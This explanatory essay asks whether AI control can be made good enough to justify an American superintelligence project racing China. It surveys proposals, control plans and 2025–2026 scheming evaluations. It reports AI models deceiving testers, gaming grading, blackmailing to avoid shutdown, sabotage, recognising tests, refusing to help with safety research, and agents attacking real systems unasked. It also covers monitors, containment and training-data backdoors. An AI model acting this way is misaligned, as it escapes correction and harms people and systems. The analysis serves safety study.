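# Can AI control be solved well enough to justify a national superintelligence project in a race with China?

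## What is a national superintelligence project, and who has called for one?

A national superintelligence project is a programme that a government leads, funds or directs in order to build superintelligence before its rivals do. Superintelligence, or ASI, means AI far more capable than the best people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Since 2024, several American analysts and a congressional advisory body have predicted or called for such a project, usually because of competition with China, since the first state to build superintelligence might be able to dictate terms to all others. Nobody knows whether people could control such a system. Supporters expect the project to solve that problem along the way. Critics answer that wanting the technology because of rivalry doesn't show that anyone can control it, and that a race makes failure more likely.

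### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most intellectual work, such as tax law or programming, at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence would outperform those people in nearly every field, by roughly as much as chess programs outperform grandmasters.

People who expect superintelligence soon after AGI usually expect an intelligence explosion, also known as recursive self-improvement, in which progress becomes very fast because AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. If an AI found a way to train its successor in half the time, and the successor found the next such improvement sooner still, years of progress could fit into months. A country whose best systems were a few months ahead when this began might then pull far ahead of the rest. Some analysts therefore think that a small lead could become a decisive advantage, meaning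 one large enough to let a single state overpower all others, including nuclear-armed ones, for example by disabling every enemy missile before launch.

Alignment means making an AI system's own goals match what its developers or users intend. Control, in the broad sense, means keeping the system acting as intended and open to correction, by any method. Suppose a coding agent is told to make a faulty program pass its tests, and it deletes the tests. A well-aligned agent would have aimed to make the program work. But a reviewer who notices the deletion, restores the tests and can shut the agent off has kept control of it, even though it is badly aligned. Some researchers use "control" only for outside safeguards like these, which work even if the system has bad aims. The broad sense is more useful for judging a national project, because a government has little reason to care which method kept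 its system under control.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. The deleted tests don't qualify, because somebody could restore them. An agent would come much closer if it copied its own model weights onto machines nobody could find. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

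### How the idea spread

Silicon Valley had talked about a "Manhattan Project" for AI for years before Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher fired by OpenAI, brought the idea to a wide public in June 2024. In the chapter *IV. The Project* of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he forecast that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, a trillion-dollar computing cluster would be built in record time, and Congress would appropriate the money. He presented this as a prediction of how Washington would act, whether or not people liked it.

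Aschenbrenner expected the government to delay on AI and then panic, as it had with Covid. In early March 2020 officials were still dismissing the virus, and within weeks Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. The atomic bomb project followed the same pattern more slowly. Einstein wrote to the president in 1939, and the resulting committee gave the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000. In March 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable, but the Americans ignored its report for months, and the full-scale effort began only in December. Aschenbrenner expected AI capabilities to become impossible to deny and some demonstration to frighten people, such as a novice making a bioweapon with AI help or an AI breaking into critical systems on its own. By 2026 or 2027, he thought, officials would be asking one another whether the country needed a Manhattan Project for AGI.

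Two episodes are weak evidence for the forecast, since Washington has met many other threats with ordinary regulation or with nothing, but it could still come true by the end of 2028. Aschenbrenner also argued that the government should run the project, because start-ups could not protect superintelligence from Chinese spies and should not be trusted to command it. He was lukewarm about the government's competence but thought the alternative was worse.

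The idea became official advice five months later, in November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). Congress created the Commission in 2000 to report on how trade with China affects national security. The top recommendation of the report's 32, as quoted by the government technology outlet MeriTalk, was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission also wanted the Pentagon to ensure that the project got priority.

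The Commission defines AGI as systems that are as good as or better than people across all cognitive domains, which is the usual meaning, but adds that they would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". That is close to superintelligence. A member of Congress who voted for an AGI programme on this wording would be voting for something well beyond a very able digital office worker. By using the word "racing", the Commission also made speed part of the mandate before anybody had said how the result would be controlled. Its advice is not binding. When Axios (2025) interviewed two of the commissioners about it the following February, Congress and the Trump administration were keen to outcompete China and had little interest in regulating the industry.

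The third text, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), published that April, gives the most detail on how to carry out such a project. Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the firm Gladstone AI spent a year on the question and spoke to more than a hundred people, including laboratory researchers, former special-forces operators, constitutional lawyers and builders of data centres. The report describes a data centre designed for security from the start, a counterintelligence campaign to disrupt rival projects abroad, and a chain of command modelled on the nuclear one, so that no single person or group could use the system unchecked. Harris and Harris expect superintelligence to give whoever builds and controls it a decisive and possibly permanent advantage, though they acknowledge that nobody may be able to control it meaningfully.

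Harris and Harris see the matter as urgent mostly because of espionage. They write that all the leading American labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (by the Chinese Communist Party), so the United States has no lead to lose until someone secures them. They cite public cases, including that of a former Google engineer who passed AI trade secrets to Chinese firms. But their evidence that all the leading labs are penetrated comes largely from unnamed insiders, and parts of their text are blacked out. They also write of "growing calls" for government involvement but name only two, from Aschenbrenner and the Commission.

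### What form a project could take

The Manhattan Project was secret, military and devoted to a single weapon. Most people who use its name for an AI project mean something looser, and Harris and Harris leave open whether the state should nationalise the laboratories or contract with them.

Under nationalisation, the government would own the companies or their AI divisions, including the weights. The journalist Spencer Ackerman argued for this in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (October 2026), on the grounds that it is dangerous to leave something he likens to a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. His argument concerns power inside the United States and would hold even if China had no AI industry. Adam Thierer argues against nationalisation in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026). He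 argues that every big technological revolution brings demands for central management or state ownership in the name of safety, security or jobs, and that AI is merely the latest example.

Aschenbrenner thought outright nationalisation possible but expected what he called "a more suave orchestration". The laboratories could form a joint venture with the big cloud companies and the government, or agree to merge, though they would have little real choice if the White House asked. Alternatively, they could become contractors like Boeing and Lockheed Martin, keeping their staff and shareholders while the Pentagon sets the requirements and reserves the military product for itself. Aschenbrenner likes this precedent because it left room for civilian business afterwards. Boeing built the B-47 and B-52 bombers with the military, then used the technology for the 707 airliner.

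The project's form matters for AI control because it affects who decides whether the next training run is safe to start. A merger would give that decision to one organisation. Contracts with four companies could leave each company to decide separately while watching what the other three do, unless the government wrote a common rule into every contract.

In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Matt Chessen, a former diplomat, and Craig Martell, once the Pentagon's chief AI officer, propose an AGI programme modelled on Apollo instead of the Manhattan Project. By their figures, each of those programmes cost about 0.4 percent of GDP a year, or around $100 billion today, but they differed in who ran them and what they were for. The AGI programme would be public and civilian-led. It would pay for safety and security research, technical approaches that companies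 neglect, power stations, shared data, and help for small businesses in adopting AI, much as agricultural extension offices once helped farmers. It would also include diplomacy with China to keep the competition from turning military.

This dispute stems from a disagreement about what the technology is. Chessen and Martell compare AGI to a general-purpose technology, where the advantage goes to the country that uses it best across the whole economy. They reject the idea that it is a "wonder weapon" that wins by existing. If they are right, most of the case for a secret sprint fails, and there is much less reason to call their programme a superintelligence project. On Aschenbrenner's view, an open programme would give the decisive technology to anyone who can read about it. Neither kind of AGI has ever existed, so Aschenbrenner argues from the atomic bomb and Chessen and Martell from the Moon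 landing, but neither analogy is strong enough to settle the question.

### What governments run in December 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they used to write "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that the order gives the new term the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people set. That definition is broad enough to include a spam filter. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, the president's science adviser also got 60 days to draft a legal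 definition. A Super Intelligence Task Force, under the Director of National Intelligence, has recently produced guidance on how companies should comply with rules on AI. The label on a federal programme therefore does not show whether the programme aims at superintelligence, and readers need to check what it spends money on.

The Genesis Mission, which the White House launched in November 2025 and the Department of Energy leads, is the obvious candidate for a national superintelligence project. The department's page *Artificial Intelligence* describes it as a single system that joins the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI. Its goal is to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). In July 2026 the department chose the mission's first projects, nearly 300 in energy, basic science and national security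 (Department of Energy, 2026, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected*).

Twelve larger awards followed in October, worth $159 million together. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes a digital copy of a fusion machine, a database of RNA structures, a tool for mapping underground heat, and a shared platform that would design particle accelerators and run them without human operators. These projects use AI to do science faster. Building a general system more capable than people is a different and far more expensive undertaking. Washenko (2026), in *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*, puts the whole mission at $5 billion, with several agencies contributing. That is about a twentieth of what Chessen and Martell estimate a single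 year of an effort the size of the Manhattan Project would cost.

Genesis, then, is not a national superintelligence project. One could still exist elsewhere in the government, because the Energy Department's list of awards doesn't cover what the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies fund.

In the summer of 2026 Trump also said that he wanted the government to take financial stakes in the big AI companies, and OpenAI proposed giving it a 5 percent stake, worth roughly $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation. Mike Masnick, who collects these reports in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026), calls this nationalisation. The word seems too strong for a 5 percent holding, which would give the Treasury a share of any profits but very little say over what the company builds. Trump described the aim as a sort of partnership with the American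 public.

The public evidence about China is weaker, and much of it comes from American bodies tasked with examining threats from China. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese companies give away model weights as part of a deliberate national strategy, backed by state policy and capital, to make other countries dependent on them. According to ChinaTechNews.com (2026), another House committee holds that Beijing wants to control the full range of AI technology, not only competitive applications. The Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has a chapter on the same ambition, from silicon wafers to model weights. Harris and Harris go furthest, suggesting that Chinese plans for AI infrastructure worth about $250 billion, adjusted for purchasing power, could be seen as the first decisive move towards a nationally coordinated ASI strategy.

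The findings are good evidence that the Chinese state backs its AI companies heavily, but they don't show whether any part of that effort is aimed at superintelligence. A government that wanted only a strong AI industry, a modern army and independence from American chips would spend money the same way.

### Four questions in one

The question of whether the United States should build superintelligence in a national project contains at least four separate questions, though people tend to answer it as one.

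Whether people can keep control of a system far more capable than they are is a technical question, and the answer does not depend on China.

Deciding how well control must work to justify going ahead with a superintelligence project takes judgment as well as measurement. No engineer promises certainty, and regulators approve aircraft knowing that some will crash. But the possible loss from superintelligence is much larger, and it would fall on people in every country, including the many who had no part in the decision.

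China's progress can justify running more risk if the realistic alternative to an American system is a Chinese one under worse control or in hostile hands. But it cannot make the American system any easier to control, and it may make control harder if developers cut testing to move faster.

Someone could think that AI control is achievable and the race with China is real, but still prefer private companies under contract or an agreement with Beijing to a state project. Ackerman wants the state to own the laboratories for reasons unrelated to beating China. Aschenbrenner wants the government in charge because he thinks the race is on, though he says he isn't confident it would do the job well.

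## What is the argument that control can be solved well enough?

People who want a national project usually argue as follows. China can build superintelligence and would not stop if the United States did. Whichever state first builds such a system and keeps control of it could dominate the rest, so coming second would be a disaster. Nobody knows how to control superintelligence yet, but researchers have made progress with weaker systems, and it looks as though more work will solve the remaining problems. A well-run project could finish that work in time, or notice that it was failing and stop. The United States should therefore start the project.

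Only two of those claims are about control. One is that the problem will prove solvable, and the other is that a well-run project would either solve it or stop. The rest are about China and military power, and supporters rely on them when there isn't enough evidence about control.

### Twelve researchers

Harris and Harris, who wrote the most detailed plan for a project, are optimistic that researchers can solve control "well enough for the purpose of a project like this". They give their reasons in a single sentence: some of America's best people are working on solutions, and the country can't let fear of failure hold it back in a race with the Chinese Communist Party. Both reasons are weak, because excellent people have worked for decades on problems they never solved, and the race affects only how badly the country needs a solution.

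Most of what they report weakens the argument that control can be solved well enough. They write that models have become harder to correct and control as they have become more capable. Almost all the alignment researchers they spoke to saw a significant chance that, without major breakthroughs, nobody will be able to control superintelligence. In private, researchers typically put the chance of losing control of such a system, once it exists, at 10 to 80 percent, and many had raised their estimates considerably in the year before the report came out.

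Those figures come from conversations with 12 current or former researchers at frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models. Harris and Harris don't explain how they chose the 12, and the range they give doesn't show whether most answers were near 10 percent or near 80. People who agree to discuss their employer's safety problems with outside investigators are probably more worried than their colleagues. Even if the 12 had been chosen at random and all had answered 10 percent or more, as many as 22 percent of lab researchers could still hold a lower figure, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Harris and Harris also saw no difference between researchers with and without a financial interest in a lab, which they take as evidence that the worry isn't a ploy to win favourable regulation. But with only 12 people, they could have detected only a very large difference.

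The interviews show that some of the people closest to the technology took loss of control very seriously, and later public statements support this. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10 percent or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. A researcher at Anthropic gave a similar figure, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Dozens of current and former officials also put the chance of losing control of AI at 10 percent or higher in a survey described in DiMolfetta's *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans* (2026). Nearly half of the survey's respondents serve or have served in the Defense Department.

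In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimated probability of extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even assuming no further progress in alignment research, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*.

These people were not all answering the same question. Suppose someone thinks that superintelligence has a 50 percent chance of arriving, that people would then have a 40 percent chance of losing control of it, and that half of such losses would end in extinction. That person should tell Harris and Harris 40 percent, the chance of losing control if superintelligence arrives, and tell Nanda 10 percent, the overall chance of extinction. The estimates also don't determine which policy to choose. Harris and Harris conclude that a project needs strict conditions. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving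 systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers would rather slow or stop frontier development.

### The conditions

Harris and Harris warn against designing a project on the hope that the world's top alignment researchers are wrong. As a first safeguard, they would probably want separate leaders for strategy, security and control to sign off before any training run that forecasters expect to produce significant weapons capabilities. The strategy lead would know how close China was, the security lead would know whether spies had got in, and the control lead would know whether the next model was likely to obey.

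They leave open how many people must agree and which decisions count as major. This matters a lot because a control lead with a veto can stop a run, but if the control lead has only one vote in three, two colleagues who think China is about to win can go ahead anyway.

A former senior intelligence executive suggested to Harris and Harris a kind of ombudsman for AI control. This would be a full-time post for someone with deep technical expertise and some authority over development and deployment across the whole project. The ombudsman would report directly to the project's leadership, because the warning signs of losing control may be ambiguous and easy to dismiss. If a model lies to its testers, engineers can train it until it passes that test without learning why it lied, and it may lie again in situations they haven't tested. Harris and Harris expect a race to make such patches very tempting.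 Many of the lab insiders they interviewed doubted that their own bosses would act on signs of deception while under pressure to ship.

They also want legal protection for researchers whose assessments contradict their managers', and a duty to report problems. The project would reserve a significant share of its computing power and staff for control methods that could work on superintelligence. They argue that the government would have to pay for most of this because companies mostly use control techniques to protect their brands, for instance by stopping a chatbot from saying something controversial. They cite OpenAI, which promised significant computing power for control research but seems not to have delivered it, judging by the departures of key technical staff.

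Containment means keeping an AI system inside a secure environment while people develop and test it. It could stop a model from copying its weights outside that environment, and catching a model trying to do so would be a useful warning. Harris and Harris suggest experiments in which testers use the project's own models to convince colleagues of something false but strategically important. Once the models became good enough at this, nobody on the project would be allowed to query them alone. Harris and Harris concede that containment probably wouldn't hold a superintelligence with its own goals for long, so they intend it for the systems that come before.

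Spies could defeat all of these controls. A former Mossad cyber operative said the worst outcome would be an American superweapon with a Chinese or Russian backdoor, which someone might plant through the training data. Such a system could obey the Chinese government even if it had passed every control test.

These conditions are sensible, and a project that met them would be much safer than one that didn't. But they are mostly ways to find out whether control works. A control lead needs a test that distinguishes a controllable model from one that behaves well because it knows people are watching. Harris and Harris reported that even the labs' best-developed plans in 2025 depended on tools to diagnose deception inside a model and methods to remove it rather than hide it, and they thought both would take major breakthroughs. After that, the labs were hoping the same techniques would keep working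 on each more capable generation.

Two further recommendations partly make up for this. The first is that the project should be able to halt if technical evidence suggests that controlling superintelligence will be too difficult. The second is better intelligence on Chinese AI, which might also give the United States the option of not building superintelligence at all. Under these provisions, the project would have to find out whether control can be solved well enough. But they are hard to reconcile with the statement that America must not let fear of failure hold it back, because a government that believes this will find it very hard to halt the project.

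### One generation at a time

Aschenbrenner (2024) makes a more technical case in *Situational Awareness*. He had spent a year on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, and he calls that problem unsolved but solvable.

He starts with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method used to train ChatGPT to behave well. People rate what the system does, and training strengthens the behavior they rate highly. This works only while the raters can tell good behavior from bad. If a system wrote a million lines of code in a programming language it had invented, a rater wouldn't know whether the code contained a security hole. Training could then reward the system for hiding one.

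Aschenbrenner proposes that people first align systems only somewhat smarter than they are, using a collection of partial methods, rather than trying to align superintelligence directly. Checking work is easier than producing it. For example, a paper may take months to write but only a couple of hours to judge. AI assistants can make checking easier still by flagging a suspicious line among hundreds of thousands of lines of code, which a human reviewer can then examine.

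Some work will be too hard for anyone to check, and there he hopes that a model trained to be honest on easy questions will stay honest on hard ones. He and his colleagues at OpenAI studied a stand-in for this problem by having a small model supervise a larger one, and found the supervision only partly effective across the gap in ability. He also expects researchers to build something like a lie detector based on models' internal workings. The first very capable systems may also reason in written English, which overseers could read.

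Once people trust these systems, they can use millions of copies for alignment research. The copies work out how to align a more capable generation, which then helps align the next. Aschenbrenner wants extremely high confidence in the methods before each tenfold increase in effective computing power, and labs that are willing to devote a large fraction of their computing to this research.

He also wants other defences, so that alignment can fail without catastrophe. The project would keep its machines off outside networks, have weaker but trusted models monitor the stronger ones, and remove biology and chemistry from the training data where it could. He doesn't think these defences would stop a true superintelligence, but they would give people more room for mistakes along the way.

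This supports the view that control is tractable, because nobody has to understand the final system to take the next step towards it. But every step has to work. If there were ten handovers, each with an independent 95 percent chance of success, the whole chain would succeed about 60 percent of the time. At 99 percent each, that would rise to about 90 percent. Real handovers wouldn't be independent. A method that had worked nine times might deserve extra trust at the tenth, but a flaw that slipped through early could corrupt all the research that followed.

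Aschenbrenner acknowledges weak points in this argument. Going from human-level systems to vastly superhuman ones might take less than a year, which would leave little time to learn from failures. He calls muddling through "in some sense a terrible plan" that may be the only one available. He is optimistic about the science but much less so about the people who would have to apply it. He thinks the labs are counting far too much on luck, and in *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay he wrote before *Situational Awareness*, he had already said that the problem is solvable "if we get our act together".

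The computer scientist Scott Aaronson worked with Leopold Aschenbrenner at OpenAI and admires his essay *Situational Awareness*. In the comments under Aaronson's blog post about the essay, a reader objected that racing makes no sense while nobody knows how to align superintelligence. If physicists had calculated that a big enough nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere, the reader wrote, an arms race would have been a terrible idea, however useful the smaller bombs were. Aaronson conceded that Aschenbrenner had "only pretty weak rebuttals" to this objection, such as the point that alignment had worked better than expected so far.

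That rebuttal grew stronger in 2025. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, was nervous early that year because models trained heavily by trial and error were cheating on tests and deceiving people. By the end of the year, he was more optimistic than he had ever been (Leike, 2026, *Alignment is not solved*). Anthropic tests its models with an auditing agent, an AI that tries to provoke the model into misbehaving while another AI judges the result. Scores improved a lot within six months. Some fairly simple additions to the training material nearly eliminated one family of failures, which included blackmailing people to avoid a shutdown.

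Leike also argues that people only need to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, rather than align superintelligence themselves. Because this AI would work at their level, they could still understand its work.

Transformer gives two more reasons why researchers' mood has improved. Models learn to understand human values from the enormous amount of human writing they are trained on. Few people in the 2010s expected this. Progress has also been gradual enough for researchers to make mistakes and correct them.

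All this is good evidence that alignment responds to effort. But Leike adds that researchers are still working "on easy mode", with models whose output they can understand, and that aligning superhuman models remains an unsolved problem. He also wrote this before the summer of 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

### Does the risk depend on the builder?

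Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, offers the most general reason for thinking that a government-run superintelligence project could succeed, though he is not calling for one and wants legislation and slower progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something seems wrong. He rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with some fixed chance of disaster, and believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. He says that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

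In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, Amodei disputes the argument that training an AI on many goals will inevitably teach it to seek power, since power helps with almost any goal. He calls this a vague conceptual argument that people mistake for proof. Researchers find that real models have a mix of humanlike motives learned from human writing, rather than a single goal they pursue regardless of the consequences. He also firmly rejects the idea that nothing can go wrong, because Anthropic's own models have deceived and blackmailed people in laboratory tests. He thinks "our odds are good" if developers and governments act decisively and carefully.

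Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this view more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz calls it the "operational excellence" theory of alignment, on which good management and moderate caution are enough. He agrees that careless developers can certainly make the danger worse and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate". He thinks Amodei has to believe the theory because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of building frontier models to show other companies how to do it responsibly.

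A motive for believing something doesn't make it false, so that point proves little. Mowshowitz's complaint about the missing argument is harder to answer. Amodei claims both that care lowers the risk and that enough care makes it very small, and these claims need different evidence. Leike's results support the first claim well. For the second, suppose careless builders would lose control 60 percent of the time and careful ones 1 percent, or suppose the figures were 90 and 40. Care lowers the risk in both cases, but only in the first could a careful government feel at all comfortable going ahead. Experience with models that people can still oversee doesn't show which case is real.

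Transformer notes that Amodei has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent. This is consistent with his view if the 25 percent reflects the choices he expects people to make, though it suggests he expects many of those choices to be bad.

Other researchers who share his view attach conditions that a national race might not meet. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, also thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try. He estimates a 7 percent existential risk from misalignment in a world that tries fairly hard, with the political will for international coordination and large investments in safety. Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science, believes safe AI is possible but that companies won't produce it without regulation. He says they would need to make their systems millions of times safer to match the risks society accepts from nuclear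 reactors.

Amodei now advises slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment. So someone who accepts his claim about choices has reason to care about how a project is run and to distrust any plan that puts speed first.

### Evidence and stakes

The evidence that control is tractable consists of a few findings. Training has reduced the misbehaviour that auditors can measure, and weak supervisors can partly steer stronger models. Models also learn a good deal of human morality from text, and developers have so far been able to fix mistakes in one generation of models before the next arrived. These findings all come from systems well short of superintelligence, because no superintelligence exists to study. The optimistic case therefore always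 has to extrapolate to the systems whose failure would do the most harm.

Much of the remaining argument concerns the consequences of losing the race. Aschenbrenner follows his chapter on alignment with one on why the free world must prevail, and he compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the US-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition had technology 20 or 30 years ahead of Iraq's, and it lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. If the comparison is right, a controlled superintelligence would be immensely valuable.

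The stakes of a race with China can justify accepting worse odds on control, much as a dying patient may reasonably take a drug that a healthy person should refuse. But "well enough" conflates how likely control is to work with how much risk a government will accept. If the prospect of a Chinese superintelligence is frightening enough, almost any degree of control will count as enough, and no test result could show that the project should stop. To avoid this, a government would have to write down its standard before it saw the results or learned how close China was.

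### Well enough to disable an enemy

Harris and Harris say a key objective would be "AI-powered denial capabilities" that let the United States stabilise the strategic situation, but they blacked out the details. Since they also call for disrupting rival AI projects, they could plausibly have in mind a system that could sabotage a Chinese training run, and perhaps Chinese weapons too. By their own standard, such a system is useless if it behaves unpredictably or causes serious side effects when carrying out its instructions.

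That is a demanding standard. If officials told the system to delay a Chinese training run, it might do so by cutting power to a whole province, including an early-warning radar. Chinese commanders couldn't then tell whether they were seeing an attack on a data centre or the start of a nuclear war, even though the system had done what its operators told it to do. For control to be good enough, the system would also have to respect limits that nobody had thought to spell out, in a network it had never seen, and probably while acting too fast for a person to step in.

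Small failure rates also add up. If a campaign involved 1,000 intrusions and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing serious unintended harm, the chance of at least one such accident would be 63 percent, assuming the failures were independent. To keep that chance below 1 percent, the system could cause such harm in no more than about one in 100,000 intrusions.

Engineers normally prove that kind of reliability by testing, but the experienced operators whom Harris and Harris interviewed all agreed that nobody knows whether a capability is real until they have used it against an adversary, so the only fully realistic test would be an attack. Offensive use would also weaken one of the safeguards. Harris and Harris accept that a project might loosen containment so that its AI could support cyber operations. The AI would then be working outside its secure environment, on a task that rewards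 stealth and breaking into computers.

Aschenbrenner suggests that less reliable control would be enough if the project kept the superintelligence in an isolated research environment and sent only its inventions into the field, such as autonomous weapons of limited ability. Less could then go wrong on the battlefield. But somebody would still have to make sure that the inventions contained nothing harmful, and would be in the same position as the rater with a million lines of unfamiliar code.

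Harris and Harris have a better idea: build the narrowest possible tools first, and hold off on general superintelligence until the project is confident of controlling it. A program that finds flaws in software, while people pick the targets and approve each use, requires far less trust than a system that plans the whole campaign. Control could plausibly be good enough for a tool like that. But if such tools are enough to hold China off, the project has much less reason to hurry towards superintelligence. If they aren't, it will need the general system, which nobody has yet shown people could control well enough to use as a weapon.

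## How controllable are the most capable AI systems of 2026?

The most capable AI systems of 2026 follow instructions nearly all the time, and developers have become much better at training them not to deceive people. But the systems still cheat fairly often on long or very hard tasks. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked another company's computers for days before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. Most of the evidence comes from the developers, who choose what to publish, and from the few outside evaluators they give access to.

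### Less deception in tests

Many researchers worry most about scheming, in which a model pursues a goal its developers don't want and hides this from them. A scheming model would behave well while people were checking, so its developers could wrongly believe they had control.

Training can make such behavior much rarer. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, wrote rules against covert actions, such as lying about one's work or secretly breaking a restriction. They trained two OpenAI models to reason about the rules before acting, then tried them on 26 sets of tests unlike the ones in training. The rate of covert actions by o3 fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But o3 dates from early 2025 and the labs have since built far stronger models, so this result does not establish the failure rate of a system that a national project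 would use.

AI agents that haven't been trained to scheme also seem to do so rarely, even when tempted. In *Evaluating and Understanding Scheming Propensity in LLM Agents*, Hopman and colleagues (2026) put agents in realistic situations where they could gain by scheming, for instance by protecting themselves from replacement or acquiring resources, and the agents almost never did. Prompts designed to make the agents more goal-directed could raise the rate, but prompts taken from real products rarely did.

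Krakovna, Lindner and Ho (2026), in *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, tested whether Gemini models would scheme during real work. A honeypot, in computer security, is a target set up to lure attackers into revealing themselves. Google DeepMind gave the models coding tasks in the software that its own alignment researchers use. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* explains that the tasks already offered a chance to tamper with a safeguard, such as the monitor that reads a model's reasoning, so nobody planted a weakness for the models to find. The models didn't scheme unprompted, but they sometimes did when the prompt gave them a hidden goal or urged them to act more independently.

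The wording of the prompt can matter a lot. In one comparison from the same account, sabotage fell from 6.2 percent to 0.2 percent when the researchers removed a threat to replace the model. The people running a national project would write their own prompts, and they might well tell their agents that everything depends on beating China. Somebody should test what such a prompt does before anyone uses it.

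Google has reported a similar result for a much newer model, Gemini 4 Argon. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that the model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, but that in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested four models from Anthropic and OpenAI as research assistants in a simulated AI lab. They found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research, but two of Anthropic's models often refused to help with it. Open refusal is much safer than sabotage because overseers can see it, but it would hinder Aschenbrenner's plan to have AI systems do most of the alignment research.

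No test of this kind can establish that a model's rate of sabotage is zero. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, the model would commit about 3,000 acts of sabotage if a project gave it a million such opportunities.

Anthropic has published the most about its overall level of risk. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) estimated a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own. In April 2026 Anthropic assessed a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. It didn't believe the model had dangerous, coherent goals of its own, but it had seen the model take misaligned actions to finish a task.

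The figures in the model's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks, fit that description. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of part of the card, gives a total failure rate of 0.8 percent on one test, against 25.0 percent for the earlier Claude Opus 4.5. When testers wrote the start of its response for it, the newer model behaved destructively 18 to 25 percent of the time, which was still about half the rate of Claude Opus 4.6. A model that rarely starts behaving destructively may therefore continue fairly often once it has started.

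### Recognising a test

All these results are less reassuring if models can tell when people are testing them. Schoen and colleagues found that their models often wrote in their reasoning that a task might be an alignment test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers strengthened that belief and more common when they weakened it. Some of the fall from 13 percent to 0.4 percent may therefore have come from models learning to recognise tests.

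Souly and colleagues counted how often a model mentioned without prompting that it seemed to be in a test, and they also asked it to tell tests from real use. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 made fewer unprompted remarks than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but both could tell the difference when asked. The drop in remarks is hard to interpret, since a model may recognize tests less often or may only mention it less often. The institute had even less evidence about GPT-5, because it could not read that model's full reasoning as it could with Anthropic's models.

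One response is to check whether a model can scheme. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues test whether models can get round oversight and understand their own circumstances, two abilities the researchers think a schemer would need. If a model lacks them, its developers can argue that it is safe whatever its goals are. That argument was sensible for weak models, but it gets harder to make with each more capable generation.

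Tests based on real work are a better answer. Krakovna and colleagues found that Gemini rarely suspected a test in their honeypots, and when it did, it was usually because of the added prompts rather than the coding environment. Their result is some of the best evidence that current models don't scheme, but it covers only one company's models on coding tasks. A national project would also want its AI to plan operations and advise commanders, and realistic tests of that work are much harder to build.

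Models can also make the opposite mistake and take the real world for a test. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity exercises. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the environment and left it online. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

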